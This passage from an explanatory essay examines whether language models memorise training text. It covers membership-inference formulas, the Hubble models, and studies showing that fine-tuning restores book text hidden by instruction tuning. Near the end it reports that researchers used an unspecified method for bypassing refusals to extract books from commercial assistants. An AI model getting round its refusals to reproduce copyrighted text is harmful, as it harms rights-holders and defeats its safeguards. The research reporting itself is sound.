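Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, $C$ is the model's capacity, and the fitted constants are $c_1 = 1.34$, $c_2 = -0.034$ and $c_3 = -33.14$. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, but only this version gives the behaviour it describes.) When the dataset is much smaller than the capacity, the score is close to 1. As the dataset grows, the score falls to 0.5.

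Morris and colleagues tested the formula by training larger models on datasets for which it predicted particular scores. The first column below is based on 64 tokens per text, as in their other experiments.

| Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters | Observed, 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

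The paper describes the predictions as generally within 1.5 points, which overstates their accuracy, since the middle ones missed by 4 and 9 points. But the formula correctly predicts that the attack becomes nearly useless at around seven tokens per parameter, and recent commercial models train on a hundred or more.

Hubble's largest model, at 62 tokens per parameter, is also well past that point, and the formula predicts an F1 of 0.500. The loss attack's AUC for texts inserted once was between 0.529 and 0.539. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.54 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.53, so the prediction is accurate enough for anyone trying to classify a single text.

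Hubble's model shows a faint trace of texts inserted only once, which is still slightly more than the formula allows. The curve's shape at high ratios is an extrapolation, and its fitting error of one or two points is almost as large as the disagreement. Hubble's inserted texts are also unlike average web text. The difference in training should have made Hubble's trace weaker than the formula predicts, because Morris and colleagues' small models made many passes over their data, about 500 for a dataset of four million texts, while Hubble's model saw each single-copy text once.

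The formula has no term for the number of copies because the data had no duplicates, so it doesn't conflict with Hubble's much higher scores at 16 copies or more. It supports the view that attacks based on loss will fail on a typical text in a commercial model's training data, but it can't rule out success on a widely copied text.

### Whether instruction tuning removes memorised text

Hubble's models have not had instruction tuning, the further training that teaches chat assistants to follow requests and often to refuse some of them. If instruction tuning erased memorised text, Hubble's results would hardly apply to the assistants that most people use.

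The evidence suggests that instruction tuning mostly hides memorised text. Ma and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B scored close to zero on all nine books in their first experiment, although the original version had memorised five of them. After they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on 500 or 1,000 extracts from other books, its scores rose for those five, and its score for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* nearly returned to the original version's level. Scores for the other four books, including two controls, did not improve. Training on so few extracts from other books could not have taught the model the text of *Alice*, which must therefore have survived instruction tuning.

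Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report the same pattern in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The original model reproduced a lot of book text, but the instruction-tuned version reproduced very little. Fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami restored most of this ability, even for books by other authors. The model also reproduced text from two novels in French, although all the fine-tuning was in English.

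Their best-known claim is that three commercial models, including GPT-4o, reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after similar fine-tuning. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the measurement behind this claim is invalid. The researchers gave each model a detailed summary of an extract and collected 100 attempts at writing it. They counted any run of five words that matched the book, whereas researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A phrase like "two cups on the table" can match by coincidence, especially when the attempts add up to about 100 times the length of the book. The summary can also reveal some of the wording.

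Liu and colleagues removed five-word overlaps with the summary and compared the books with unrelated ones to estimate how many matches occur by chance. Neither step fully measures how much a summary reveals about a book's text. To measure this, they would need to test the fine-tuned models on summaries of books the models can't have seen.

Their own breakdown by match length shows how much the threshold matters. When they tested the models on books by authors who were not in the fine-tuning data, coverage averaged 48.5% of a book, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of 50 words or more. That is roughly 3% of a typical book. Some books were large exceptions, such as *Coraline*, 69% of which was covered by matches of that length with GPT-4o. Cooper accepts the longest matches as real extraction and agrees that fine-tuning can reveal text memorised in earlier training, but disputes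 how much of a typical book it reveals.

Extracting book text from a model does not always require fine-tuning. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes trying to get book text from four commercial assistants by asking them to continue a short opening phrase and then to keep going. Two complied with the first request, and the other two complied only after the researchers used a method for bypassing refusals. The extraction did not always succeed.

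A chat assistant's failure to reproduce a text on request is poor evidence that its model has not memorised it. Hubble's models have no instruction tuning, so their scores better indicate what someone with fine-tuning access could recover than what an ordinary user would see.
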